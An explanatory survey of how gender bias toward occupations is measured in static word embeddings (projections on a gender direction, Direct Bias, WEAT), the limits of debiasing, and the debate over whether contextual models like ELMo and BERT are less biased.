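# Gender bias against occupations in word embeddings, and whether contextual models reduce it

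## Word embeddings and the question of gender bias

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, called a vector, that a computer program can use. Embeddings became a standard part of language software in the 2010s because words with related meanings have vectors that are near each other, which lets programs compare words by meaning as well as spelling. In 2016, researchers showed that embeddings also place many occupations nearer to the words for one gender than to those for the other. For example, "nurse" is nearer to "she" and "architect" is nearer to "he". Contextual embeddings, which take the whole sentence into account, came into wide use from 2018, and researchers have disagreed about whether they have the same bias.

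### How a word gets its vector

Embeddings are based on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings appear near similar words. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), illustrates this with "ongchoi", a word most English speakers don't know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic, goes well over rice and has leaves that come with salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar sentences.

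The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count. Take a window of, say, four words on either side of a target word, go through a large body of text, and record how often every other word falls inside the window. Jurafsky and Martin give such counts from Wikipedia, and two columns of them are enough for a picture:

| Word | Times near "pie" | Times near "computer" |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 2 |
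| digital | 5 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector of two numbers. On a sheet of paper, with "pie" up the side and "computer" along the bottom, the arrow for "cherry" points almost straight up. The arrows for "digital" and "information" both lie almost flat, and the one for "information" is about twice as long. Frequent words have longer arrows simply because they have more neighbours to count, so the usual measure of similarity ignores length and uses only the angle between two arrows. It is the cosine of that angle:

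cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the formula multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom divides that sum by both vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It is almost exactly 1 for "digital" and "information", and about 0.006 for "cherry" and "information".

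Vectors of raw counts are unwieldy because they have one number for every word in the vocabulary, and nearly all of those numbers are zero. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, a method from Google that uses prediction instead of counting and needs only a few hundred numbers per word. One version predicts a word from the words around it, while the other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle.

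In the common form of skip-gram, every word starts with a random vector. When the program finds "apricot jam" in the text, it moves the vectors for "apricot" and "jam" slightly closer together. It then draws a few random words from the vocabulary, such as "Tolstoy", and moves "apricot" away from them. These shifts train the program to predict which words appear near each other, but people use only the resulting vectors. GloVe, the other widely used method of that period, also produces a vector for each word, but works from co-occurrence statistics for the whole body of text.

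Directions in the resulting space carry meaning as well as distances. Mikolov and colleagues reported that if one takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man" and adds "woman", the nearest word is "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" therefore runs roughly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". (The same arithmetic turns "computer programmer" into "homemaker".)

Word embeddings pick up gender from neighbouring words in the training text, often indirectly, without anyone labelling words as male or female. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers tend not to state what they take for granted. Counting only these phrases would classify "nurse" as male, but its vector lies closer to "female" than to "male" because training draws on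 all the contexts in which the word appears.

### One vector per word, or one per sentence

Word2vec and GloVe produce *static embeddings*, which are tables that give each word one vector, whatever the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined a word2vec embedding of Google News articles that covers 3 million words and phrases with 300 numbers each. A *contextual embedding* is a vector that a model computes for a word in a particular sentence. A contextual model gives "engineer" different vectors in "the engineer went back to her home" and "the engineer went back to his home" because it uses the rest of the sentence in the calculation, whereas a static table gives the same 300 numbers both times.

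The gain is easiest to see with ambiguous words. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) looked up the nearest neighbours of "play". In GloVe, these were words such as "playing", "game", "players" and "football", and none related to theatre. In ELMo, their contextual model, "play" in a sentence about Broadway was closest to "play" in another sentence about actors and their roles, and "play" in a baseball report was closest to "play" in another sentence about sport.

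Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vectors vary between sentences in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. He ran sentences that share words through each model and calculated how much of the variation among one word's vectors a single fixed vector could explain at most. After a correction for the tendency of all vectors in these models to point in similar directions, the average was under 5% in every layer of all three models. Multiple meanings are not the main cause of this variation, since "the" and "of" had some of the most variable vectors. Because a contextual model has no single vector for "nurse", researchers testing it for bias must decide which sentences to take the vector from.

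Most of the argument over contextual embeddings concerns ELMo and BERT, and the differences between them affect what a researcher can test.

ELMo first builds a vector for each word from its letters, ignoring the rest of the sentence. Two layers of a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary, then add context. One half of the network works from left to right and learns to predict the next word, the other works from right to left and learns to predict the previous one, and the model combines their results. Each word therefore has three vectors, one from its spelling and one from each contextual layer, which users can take separately or combine in a weighted average. Because each vector represents a whole word, researchers can apply tests designed for static embeddings with fairly little change.

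Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built BERT at Google. It is a transformer, a network in which the calculation for each word can draw directly on every other word in the input. BERT learns by filling in blanks. The training program picks 15% of the text at random, replaces most of it with blanks, and adjusts the model to give the missing words a higher probability. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a blank replaces the last word of "lunch was delicious". Every layer of BERT uses the words on both sides of the blank together, whereas ELMo trains a separate predictor for each direction and combines only their results.

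Masked-word prediction, as this blank-filling is known, gives researchers a second way to test for bias. They can put the blank where a pronoun would stand in a sentence about a nurse and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she", without measuring angles between vectors. Testing the vectors themselves is harder in BERT than in ELMo. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces and splits any word outside it into several pieces. An unusual job title may therefore have two or three vectors in one sentence, which the researcher has to combine. Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019) chose ELMo over BERT in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* to avoid that extra step. Researchers also have to account for BERT's layers. The smaller of the two original models has twelve, each with its own vector of 768 numbers for every piece, and Ethayarajh found that vectors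 generally depend more on the sentence in the higher layers.

### What counts as bias against an occupation

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish words that refer to one gender by definition, such as "waitress", "businesswoman" and "brother", from words that do not, such as "nurse", "receptionist" and "flight attendant". In most of this research, an embedding has a gender bias against an occupation when the occupation's name is neutral by definition but its vector lies closer to one gender's words than to the other's.

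An occupation word shows gender bias when its vector is closer to "woman" than to "man", or the reverse. Closeness to "woman" alone doesn't show bias, since "nurse" is also fairly close to "man" because all three words denote people. As an invented example, suppose vectors had only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for whatever "she" and "he" have in common. Let "she" be (0.6, 0.8), "he" (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" (0.28, 0.96). The cosine of "nurse" is then 0.94 with "she" and 0.60 with "he". Both are high, and the gap between them is the bias. An occupation at (0, 1) would score 0.80 with each and have no bias. Real embeddings have no single coordinate for gender, so researchers must first find the direction that represents it.

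"Neutral" here describes a word's meaning, not the workforce. Most nurses are women, but an embedding that matched the employment figures perfectly would still count as biased on this definition. This may seem strict, but the best argument for it is probably the practical one that a program comparing two applicants for a nursing job should not prefer one because of who usually does the work. Jurafsky and Martin also report that embeddings' biases are more exaggerated than actual employment statistics, so the biases can be only partly defended as a reflection of society.

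Some words are gendered by definition. "Waitress", for example, should lie closer to "she" than to "he", and a correction that removed the difference would damage the vector. When Bolukbasi and colleagues asked American crowd workers for examples, the workers gave "waitress" and "menswear" as words gendered by definition, and "sewing" and "football" as words gendered by stereotype. The distinction is not always clear, as with "actor", which can refer to anyone but tends to suggest a man, and which has the female counterpart "actress".

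Contextual models add a third source of gender, the sentence itself. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "The engineer went back to her home." The word "her" shows that this engineer is a woman, so a vector for "engineer" that reflects this is accurate. A program translating the sentence into Spanish, which has separate words for a male and a female engineer, would need that information. Zhao and colleagues found signs that ELMo partly separates the gender stated in the sentence from the gender stereotypically associated with the occupation. When they swapped the pronouns in pairs of sentences and compared the vectors of the occupation words, they found two main directions of variation. One followed the pronoun. The other seemed to group "lawyer" and "developer" on one side and "cashier" and "nurse" on the other, and only this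 second pattern is a stereotype.

Gendered words in a sentence can distort a measurement of bias in a contextual model, because each word's vector depends on the sentence around it. If a researcher samples news sentences about engineers and many of them contain "he", the vectors for "engineer" will lean male because of the pronoun, and a careless test would record this as bias. Researchers can guard against this by discarding sentences that contain gendered words, or by running each sentence twice, the second time with the genders swapped. Static embeddings don't have this problem because they give a word the same vector in every sentence.

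### Why it matters, and what is in dispute

Bias in these vectors is a practical concern because other software uses them as input. By 2016 researchers had applied embeddings to web search and to the automatic reading of CVs. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science doctoral students at a university whose directory holds 127 pages that differ only in the students' names. If the embedding places computing terms closer to male names, the search engine could rank John's page above Mary's. Jurafsky and Martin raise a similar possibility for hiring, where a program searching for programmers or doctors might give less weight to documents with women's names. Both examples are hypothetical. The stakes are higher in medicine, where researchers have trained embeddings and BERT-style models on hospital notes and other medical text. In these models, a link between a gender and a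 disease may be a stereotype or sound medical knowledge.

Research since 2019 has reached three different conclusions about whether contextual embeddings reduce gender bias. Basta and colleagues concluded that they are less biased than static embeddings, even static ones already altered to reduce bias. Zhao and colleagues found that ELMo, a contextual model, still contains the bias and passes it on to a system built on top of it. Other work concludes that the available tests cannot settle the question, because they were designed for static embeddings and can give conflicting results even for a single model.

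## How gender bias against occupations was measured in static embeddings

The dispute over contextual models starts from two methods that researchers developed in 2016 to measure gender bias in static embeddings. One measures how far occupation words lie along a direction in the vector space that represents gender. The other compares groups of words by their closeness to lists of female and male words. Both methods show that static embeddings associate many occupations with one gender, a result that researchers on all sides accept. They agree less on whether the association follows the actual workforce or people's stereotypes, and on whether it can be removed.

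### Finding the gender direction

The simplest way to represent gender as a direction is to subtract the vector for "he" from the vector for "she". Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with the Google News vectors and measured how far each occupation's vector lies along this direction, called its *projection*. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser. Those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protégé, philosopher, captain and architect.

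To test whether people would recognise this pattern, Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten American crowd workers rate each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The ratings and the projections had a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean that they put the occupations in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated. The researchers also projected the same occupations in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages. The results from the two embeddings had a higher rank correlation, 0.81, so the pattern does not depend on one collection of news articles or one training method.

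A single pair of words is an unreliable basis for a gender direction because most words have other uses. "Man", for example, is also an exclamation and a verb, as in "man the station". So Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs, which included pronouns, family words such as "mother" and "father", and the names "Mary" and "John". They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and scaled the ten differences to the same length. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such line at right angles to it, and so on. The first line accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, whereas with ten random vectors each line's share of the variation declines gradually from the first to the last. They took this first line as the *gender direction*.

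The ten differences are only roughly parallel. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) reports an average cosine of 0.5 between them, compared with 0.00 for differences between randomly chosen words. The pairs clearly share something, but each also has its own features.

### Direct Bias

Direct Bias combines the leanings of many words into one figure for an embedding. The researcher chooses a set of words N that ought to be neutral, such as a list of occupations, and takes the cosine of each with the gender direction g:

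Direct Bias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The sum runs over every word w in the set, and |N| is the number of words. The exponent c controls how strict the measure is. Researchers normally set it to 1, which makes Direct Bias the average absolute cosine. If c is 0, any word with a nonzero cosine counts as 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this setting for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable.

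Suppose that "nurse" has a cosine of 0.30 with the gender direction, "engineer" −0.20 and "clerk" 0.05, where positive means female. Direct Bias is (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.18. The ordinary average, with the signs left in, is only 0.05, because the female lean of "nurse" and the male lean of "engineer" largely cancel. Dropping the signs keeps an embedding full of stereotypes in both directions from looking neutral, but the score no longer shows which occupations lean which way. Random error doesn't cancel either, so noisy cosines will raise the score.

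Direct Bias was 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. It is hard to say how large 0.08 is. A cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, nearly a right angle, and the cosines one should expect also depend on how many dimensions the vectors have. Zhang and colleagues note that it is unclear at what point a score becomes a problem.

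Scores for individual occupations are less reliable than the single figure for the embedding might suggest. Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions with each of the ten pairs separately, and only about a quarter leaned the same way with every pair. Small changes to the occupation word also affected the scores. On the she–he line, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female, even though the singular and plural carry the same stereotype.

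This criticism applies most directly to results that use a single pair, including the correlations of 0.51 and 0.81. Combining ten pairs was meant to even out such quirks, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the combined direction. Their results are still a good reason not to rely much on the score of one job title.

### Why analogies are weak evidence

The analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", is the most famous evidence of bias in embeddings, but also some of the weakest.

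That analogy came from the standard solver, which takes three words and returns a fourth. For a more systematic count, Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote a method that needs only the words "she" and "he". It searches the vocabulary for pairs of words whose difference is nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". The two words must also be within 60 degrees of each other, which keeps their meanings related. Ten crowd workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least five of the ten considered 29 pairs stereotypical, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and at least five considered 72 pairs appropriate, including queen–king and ovarian cancer–prostate cancer. The 29 pairs are 19% of a list selected for its relation to "she" and "he", so the figure is not an estimate of how much of the whole vocabulary is biased.

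Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out a serious flaw in the standard analogy solver. Its code prevents it from returning any word in the question, so it can never answer "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor", even though that is arguably the unbiased answer. When Nissim and colleagues removed the restriction, the solver returned "doctor" for this question and "computer programmer" for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to".

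These new answers don't show that the embedding is free of bias. Without the restriction, the solver also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. The vectors for "man" and "woman" are so similar that subtracting one and adding the other changes the result only slightly, and the nearest word is usually the one the solver started from. The unrestricted solver would therefore return "doctor" from most embeddings, whether or not they were biased.

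Bolukbasi and colleagues' own method avoids hand-picked questions, but it is sensitive to its settings. They searched only the 50,000 most frequent words, and "gynecologist" is number 51,839. Nissim and colleagues varied the size of the vocabulary and the permitted distance between the two words, and completed "man is to doctor as woman is to" each time:

| Words searched | Distance limit | Answer |
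|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.0 (original setting) | midwife |
| 25,000 | 1.0 | nurse |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | gynecologist |
| 50,000 | 0.8 | doctors |
| 50,000 | 1.2 | woman |

"Nurse" looks like a stereotype, "doctors" does not, and "gynecologist" probably reflects the sex of the patients. Researchers have no correct answer to tune the settings against, so they could choose the ones that produce the most striking result.

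Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that "homemaker" has nothing to do with gender. The vectors for "computer programmer" and "homemaker" have a cosine of 0.50, against an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words, and the solver tends to return words close to the one in the question. For example, it completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples", although gender plays no part there. This explains why "homemaker" was a candidate but not fully why it ranked first, since the solver also gives higher scores to words that are closer to "woman" than to "man", and "homemaker" was the most female occupation on the she–he line. The projections are better evidence than the analogy because they cover a whole list of occupations and don't exclude any answers.

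### The association test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In that test, people sort words into pairs of categories, and they tend to respond faster when the paired categories seem to them to belong together. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors.

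WEAT needs four lists of words. Two are *target* lists, X and Y, for example stereotypically female and stereotypically male occupations. The other two are *attribute* lists, A and B, for example female words ("woman", "she", "daughter") and male words ("man", "he", "son"). The association of a single target word w is its average cosine with the female words minus its average cosine with the male words:

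s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

If each attribute list contains only one word, this is the same as projecting w onto the difference between the two words, so WEAT and the simplest form of Direct Bias start from the same quantity. They differ in what they do with it. WEAT compares the two target lists and reports an effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

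Suppose that "nurse" and "librarian" have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and "engineer" and "carpenter" have −0.04 and −0.08. The averages are 0.08 and −0.06, which gives a gap of 0.14. The standard deviation of all four numbers is about 0.073, so the effect size is 0.14 / 0.073, or about 1.92. The highest possible value is 2, which occurs when every word in a list has the same association and the two lists differ. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version, which divides by three instead of four, would give 1.67, so results are comparable only if researchers use the same one.)

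Halving all four associations reduces the gap to 0.07, but it also halves the standard deviation, so the effect size is still 1.92. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two lists separate and does not measure how strong the associations are. By contrast, halving every cosine halves the Direct Bias score, so an embedding can have half the Direct Bias of another and the same effect size. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), which applies WEAT to European languages, contains a related warning that an effect size may be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed in the space.

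The p-value comes from a permutation test, which works out how easily chance could produce such a result. The program pools the target words, divides them into two equal lists in every possible way, and calculates the difference between the lists each time. The p-value is the share of these divisions that separate the words at least as well as the original one. The example has four target words, which can form two labelled lists of two in only six ways. The original division gives the largest difference of the six, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. The effect size is close to the maximum, but the result is not statistically significant because there are too few words. With eight words in each list, there are 12,870 divisions, so much smaller p-values are possible.

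Caliskan and colleagues ran ten such tests on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. Three concerned gender, and each had eight words per list:

| Association tested | Effect size in GloVe | p-value | Effect size in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 | 0.001 | 0.72 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with the arts | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
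| Male words with science, female words with the arts | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.47 |

The effect size in the psychological studies describes variation among human participants, while in WEAT it describes variation among words. Caliskan and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two, so the first row doesn't show that GloVe is more biased than people.

The choice of words can also greatly affect the result. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, repeated the career and family comparison with another GloVe embedding and longer lists of career and family words. They too found a clear separation with the original sixteen names. When they replaced these with a much larger set from a baby-name website, the difference between male and female names almost disappeared. The original names came from a psychological study and are all common in the United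 States, so the strong result may reflect names like "John" and "Amy" more than male and female names in general.

### Employment or stereotype

To test particular occupations, which those three tests don't cover, Caliskan and colleagues used a variant that scores one word at a time and compares the scores with real-world data. They took 50 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2015 figures, shortening titles where necessary, so that "chemical engineer" became "engineer". They scored each occupation by dividing its association with female words by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the gender words. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation.

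A correlation this high suggests that the vectors largely reflect who does which job. Other studies found weaker correlations. Sutton and colleagues compared the vectors for 62 occupations with official UK employment figures and found a correlation of 0.57 (later in the paper they give it as 53%). Their vectors came from Wikipedia and international news agencies, so British employment may have been a poor match for the text. "Secretary" also came out among the most male occupations, probably because news agencies write so often about secretaries of state. A static embedding has only one vector per word, so it can't separate that meaning from the office job.

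Embedding bias that closely matches employment may still reflect stereotypes, because people's stereotypes also tend to follow who does the work. A study has to measure both to separate them. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) did so with the Google News vectors. It measured whether each occupation lay closer to the average vector for a list of words for women or to that for a list of words for men. On its own, women's share of the workforce in 2015, on a logarithmic scale, explained 46% of the variation in this bias. Occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women had almost no measurable bias.

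Garg and colleagues then added the stereotype ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected from crowd workers. For the occupations that had both kinds of data, the ratings explained 66% of the variation in the embedding's gender bias, and the employment figures explained 41%. In a regression that included both, the ratings remained a strong predictor, while the employment figures added little information and were no longer statistically significant.

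A second calculation led to the same conclusion. Garg and colleagues used the gender makeup of each occupation's workforce to predict both the embedding's bias and the crowd ratings. The errors in the two predictions had a correlation of 0.65. If an occupation's vector was more female than predicted, people also tended to regard the occupation as more feminine than predicted.

This is good evidence that the Google News vectors follow stereotypes more closely than employment, but it does not show that employment is irrelevant. The two predictors overlap heavily, so their effects are hard to separate in a regression. The news articles also span several years, while the employment figures cover only one. Over longer periods, embeddings do track employment. Garg and colleagues examined embeddings trained on historical American texts from each decade between 1910 and 1990, and found that gender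 bias correlated significantly with employment in every decade. The average male bias shrank as more women entered these occupations between the 1950s and the 1990s.

Using cosines may also explain part of the mismatch with employment. Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, argue that a cosine between "nurse" and "she" reflects every neighbour the two words share, including some that are not about gender as such. In their Wikipedia vectors, the neighbours that contributed most to the female bias of "nurse" were "midwife", "nurse" itself, "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina". They proposed directly measuring how strongly an occupation co-occurs with gender words, using estimates rebuilt from the trained model. These scores matched US employment figures better than cosines did for every type of embedding they tried,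 and showed a stronger female bias in a few occupations.

Rekabsaz and colleagues used many gender words and adjusted for each word's frequency, so a few odd phrases have less influence on their result. The result is therefore compatible with Bolukbasi and colleagues' warning that direct counts are misleading, since "male nurse" is more common than "female nurse". It means that a correlation with employment depends on how bias is measured as well as on the text.

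### Arabic and other languages

Both methods assume that an occupation's name is gender-neutral, which is not true in many languages. Arabic has separate masculine and feminine words for a nurse, and the feminine word ought to lie closer to "she". Mourad, Abu Salem and Elbassuoni (2025), in *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings*, therefore tested whether the two words lean equally far towards their own genders. If the feminine word leans further, they count the occupation as biased towards women. They also trained a classifier to identify the part of each vector that reflects grammatical gender, removed that part and repeated the measurements.

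They applied this to Lebanese newspaper archives, Arabic Wikipedia, and online newspapers from the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Morocco. Nurse, house cleaner, maid, secretary and dancer were associated with women in every collection. Researcher, doctor and professor were also associated with women in the Moroccan newspapers. On their Arabic version of WEAT, the embeddings from every collection associated men with careers and science, and women with family and the arts.

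Mourad and colleagues note that the Arab world has little census data on men and women in different occupations, which makes text an attractive substitute. The results of Garg and colleagues suggest caution. If vectors follow stereotypes more closely than employment, the Moroccan result may show a difference in how newspapers write about women doctors, not necessarily in how many there are.

### Removing the gender direction

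Bolukbasi and colleagues called their main procedure for subtracting gender from word vectors *hard debiasing*. It has two steps. The first, neutralising, sets the projection of every gender-neutral word on the gender direction to zero and stretches the vector back to its original length. In the invented two-number example from the previous section, where the first number stood for gender, "nurse" was (0.28, 0.96). Removing the gender part leaves (0, 0.96), and stretching gives (0, 1). Its cosine with "she" falls from 0.94 to 0.80, and its cosine with "he" rises from 0.60 to 0.80.

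The other step, equalising, deals with pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", which differ in more than gender. "Babysit", for instance, is much closer to "grandmother". Equalising makes the two words identical in everything except gender, so that every neutral word is equally close to both. The drawback is that it also erases differences in usage, such as that English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one. Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a softer version that preserved more of the original vectors but removed fewer stereotypes.

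Researchers must also decide which words keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to list 218 gender-specific words, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 across the full vocabulary. They treated all other words as neutral.

The procedure worked by their own tests. The share of generated analogies that crowd workers considered stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". The vectors did as well as before on standard tests of word similarity and analogy. Sutton and colleagues tried a simpler version, which sets every word's projection on the herself–himself line to zero. The correlation between their 62 occupations and British employment then fell to 0.178, which is not statistically significant.

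All of these tests measure bias by comparing words with "she", "he" and similar terms, and debiasing alters that relationship. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) instead examined how similar the supposedly neutral words are to one another. They found that almost all of these similarities survive debiasing. For example, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

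The gender direction contributes to the cosine between two words only the product of each word's cosine with that direction. For two occupations with cosines of 0.08, the average in the Google News vectors, that product is 0.0064, so removing the direction barely changes how similar they are. Strongly gendered words can be exceptions. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noticed that "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and calculated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". They called this *indirect bias*. After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to "softball", but they did not measure how much indirect bias remained across the vocabulary.

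Gonen and Goldberg measured the gender bias that remained after debiasing in three ways. They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words in the original embedding, excluding words with a gender by definition, and sorted their debiased vectors into two clusters without using any gender information. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict whether 4,000 others had originally leaned male or female. Finally, for each profession, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours had originally leaned male and compared this count with the profession's original bias. They ran the same tests on GN-GloVe, a 2018 version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in a single number that users can leave out.

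| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster matching their original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Original lean predicted correctly by the classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between professions' bias and their male neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would get about half the words right in the first two tests, so most of the information about gender remained after debiasing. In the association test, Gonen and Goldberg used male and female names and still found statistically significant links with career and family, with mathematics and the arts, and with science and the arts in both debiased embeddings.

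The clustering and classification figures come from the most strongly biased words in the vocabulary, and would probably be lower for mildly biased words. The test on professions uses a list that Bolukbasi and colleagues compiled without regard to bias. On that list, hard debiasing lowered the correlation in the Google News vectors from 0.747 to 0.606. Hard debiasing therefore weakens the pattern as well as changing the score, but most of the pattern remains. Basta and colleagues later adapted the clustering and classification tests to ELMo.

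Gonen and Goldberg argue that these remaining similarities are more likely to cause discrimination than an occupation's closeness to "he" or "she". They give the example of a program trained to assess CVs using past hiring decisions that favoured men. Even if the CVs contain no names or pronouns, the program can learn to give higher scores for words typical of men's CVs, and then for other words with similar vectors.

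## The view that contextual embeddings are less biased

Hard debiasing left most of the gender pattern in static vectors, so by 2019 there was good reason to hope that contextual models would avoid the problem. A static embedding has one vector for "nurse", and every stereotyped sentence about nurses in the training text has helped to shape it. A contextual model calculates a new vector each time the word appears. In a sentence about a nurse who is late for a train, much of the vector will concern trains and lateness, leaving a smaller share for what the model has learned about nurses in general. Ethayarajh found that a single fixed vector could explain less than 5% of the variation among a word's contextual vectors, which fits this argument.

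Two studies from 2019 support the view with measurements. Basta and colleagues adapted five tests from research on static embeddings to ELMo, which was less biased than word2vec on most of them. Sahlgren and Olsson (2019) matched names with occupations in several pretrained Swedish embeddings, and found the most bias in the word-based embeddings and the least in the contextual models. The two studies' agreement across different tests and languages gives the view some support, although results based on names can depend heavily on which names the researchers pick. Researchers who repeat the claim usually cite Basta and colleagues, so it depends mostly on those five tests.

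### Adapting the static tests to ELMo

Basta and colleagues avoided BERT because they worried that combining its word pieces into whole-word vectors would interfere with the analysis. All their results are therefore about ELMo, although the paper's title refers to contextualized embeddings in general.

They took their sentences from the English half of an English–German news corpus, about 465,000 lines. Their word lists came from Bolukbasi and colleagues and from Gonen and Goldberg, and they left out words that did not occur in the corpus. For static embeddings, they used the figures in those two papers rather than rerunning the tests.

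Basta and colleagues first had to find a gender direction in ELMo, which has no single vector for "she" or "he". They sampled sentences that contained a word from one of the standard gendered pairs, and made a copy of each with the opposite word in its place. For example, "The woman opened the letter" would become "The man opened the letter". They ran both sentences through ELMo and subtracted one gendered word's vector from the other's. Because the rest of the sentence is the same both times, much of its influence cancels out. They then applied principal component analysis to all the differences, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done with ten pairs of static word vectors.

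Basta and colleagues found a gender direction in ELMo too. The first principal component accounted for much more of the variation than any other, while for random words the share declined only gradually from one component to the next. The first component was less dominant than in word2vec, however, which they took as a possible sign of less bias.

That interpretation is doubtful, because the words in these pairs are gendered by definition and even an unbiased embedding should distinguish "he" from "she". The first component's share depends on how parallel the differences are. In ELMo the differences also vary with the sampled sentences, which would lower the share even if the model represented gender as strongly as word2vec does.

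To calculate Direct Bias, Basta and colleagues collected sentences that contained an occupation and dropped those that also contained a word from the gendered pairs, such as "he was my doctor", so that the pronoun would not affect the vector for "doctor". The filter was not complete, since a sentence with "congressman" could still get through. But leftover words of this kind would be more likely to raise ELMo's score than to lower it, so they don't explain the low result of 0.03, against 0.08 for word2vec. (Whether cosines from two such different models are comparable is another matter.)

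The table gives the four tests that produced a single figure. The static figures for the last three come from Gonen and Goldberg, and some differ from those Basta and colleagues print.

| Test | ELMo | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Bias | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Words in the cluster matching their original lean | 70.1% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Original lean predicted correctly by the classifier | 85.56% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
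| Correlation between professions' bias and their neighbours' gender | 0.89 | 0.747 | 0.606 |

### Clusters and classifiers

The clustering result is the best evidence for the view. Basta and colleagues used the same word list as Gonen and Goldberg, and took each word's ELMo vector from a single randomly chosen sentence so that no word could appear in both clusters. Over ten runs with different sentences, between 69.1% and 71.3% of the words fell in the cluster that matched their gender lean. The average was 70.1%, which is above the 50% or so expected by chance but well below the figure for even the debiased static vectors.

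The choice of words favours ELMo, though. The list consists of the words most strongly associated with one gender in word2vec, such as "bridal", "diet", "cigar" and "teammates". These words are bound to separate well in word2vec, but they may not be the most gendered words in ELMo. A fairer comparison would test both models on this list and on a second list of the most gendered words in ELMo.

Clustering can also miss gender information that is present but not prominent. It splits words along their largest differences, which in ELMo may come more from the sampled sentences than from gender. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can find gender information even when other differences are larger. Basta and colleagues repeated Gonen and Goldberg's classifier test, again ten times with different sentences, and the classifier predicted the original lean correctly 85.56% of the time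 on average. ELMo's vectors therefore contain a good deal of gender information that clustering missed.

Basta and colleagues appear to have swapped the two figures for static embeddings in this test. They give 88.88% for the original vectors and 98.25% for the debiased ones, whereas Gonen and Goldberg, who ran the experiment, report the reverse. Gonen and Goldberg's order is also more plausible, because removing the gender direction should not make gender easier to predict.

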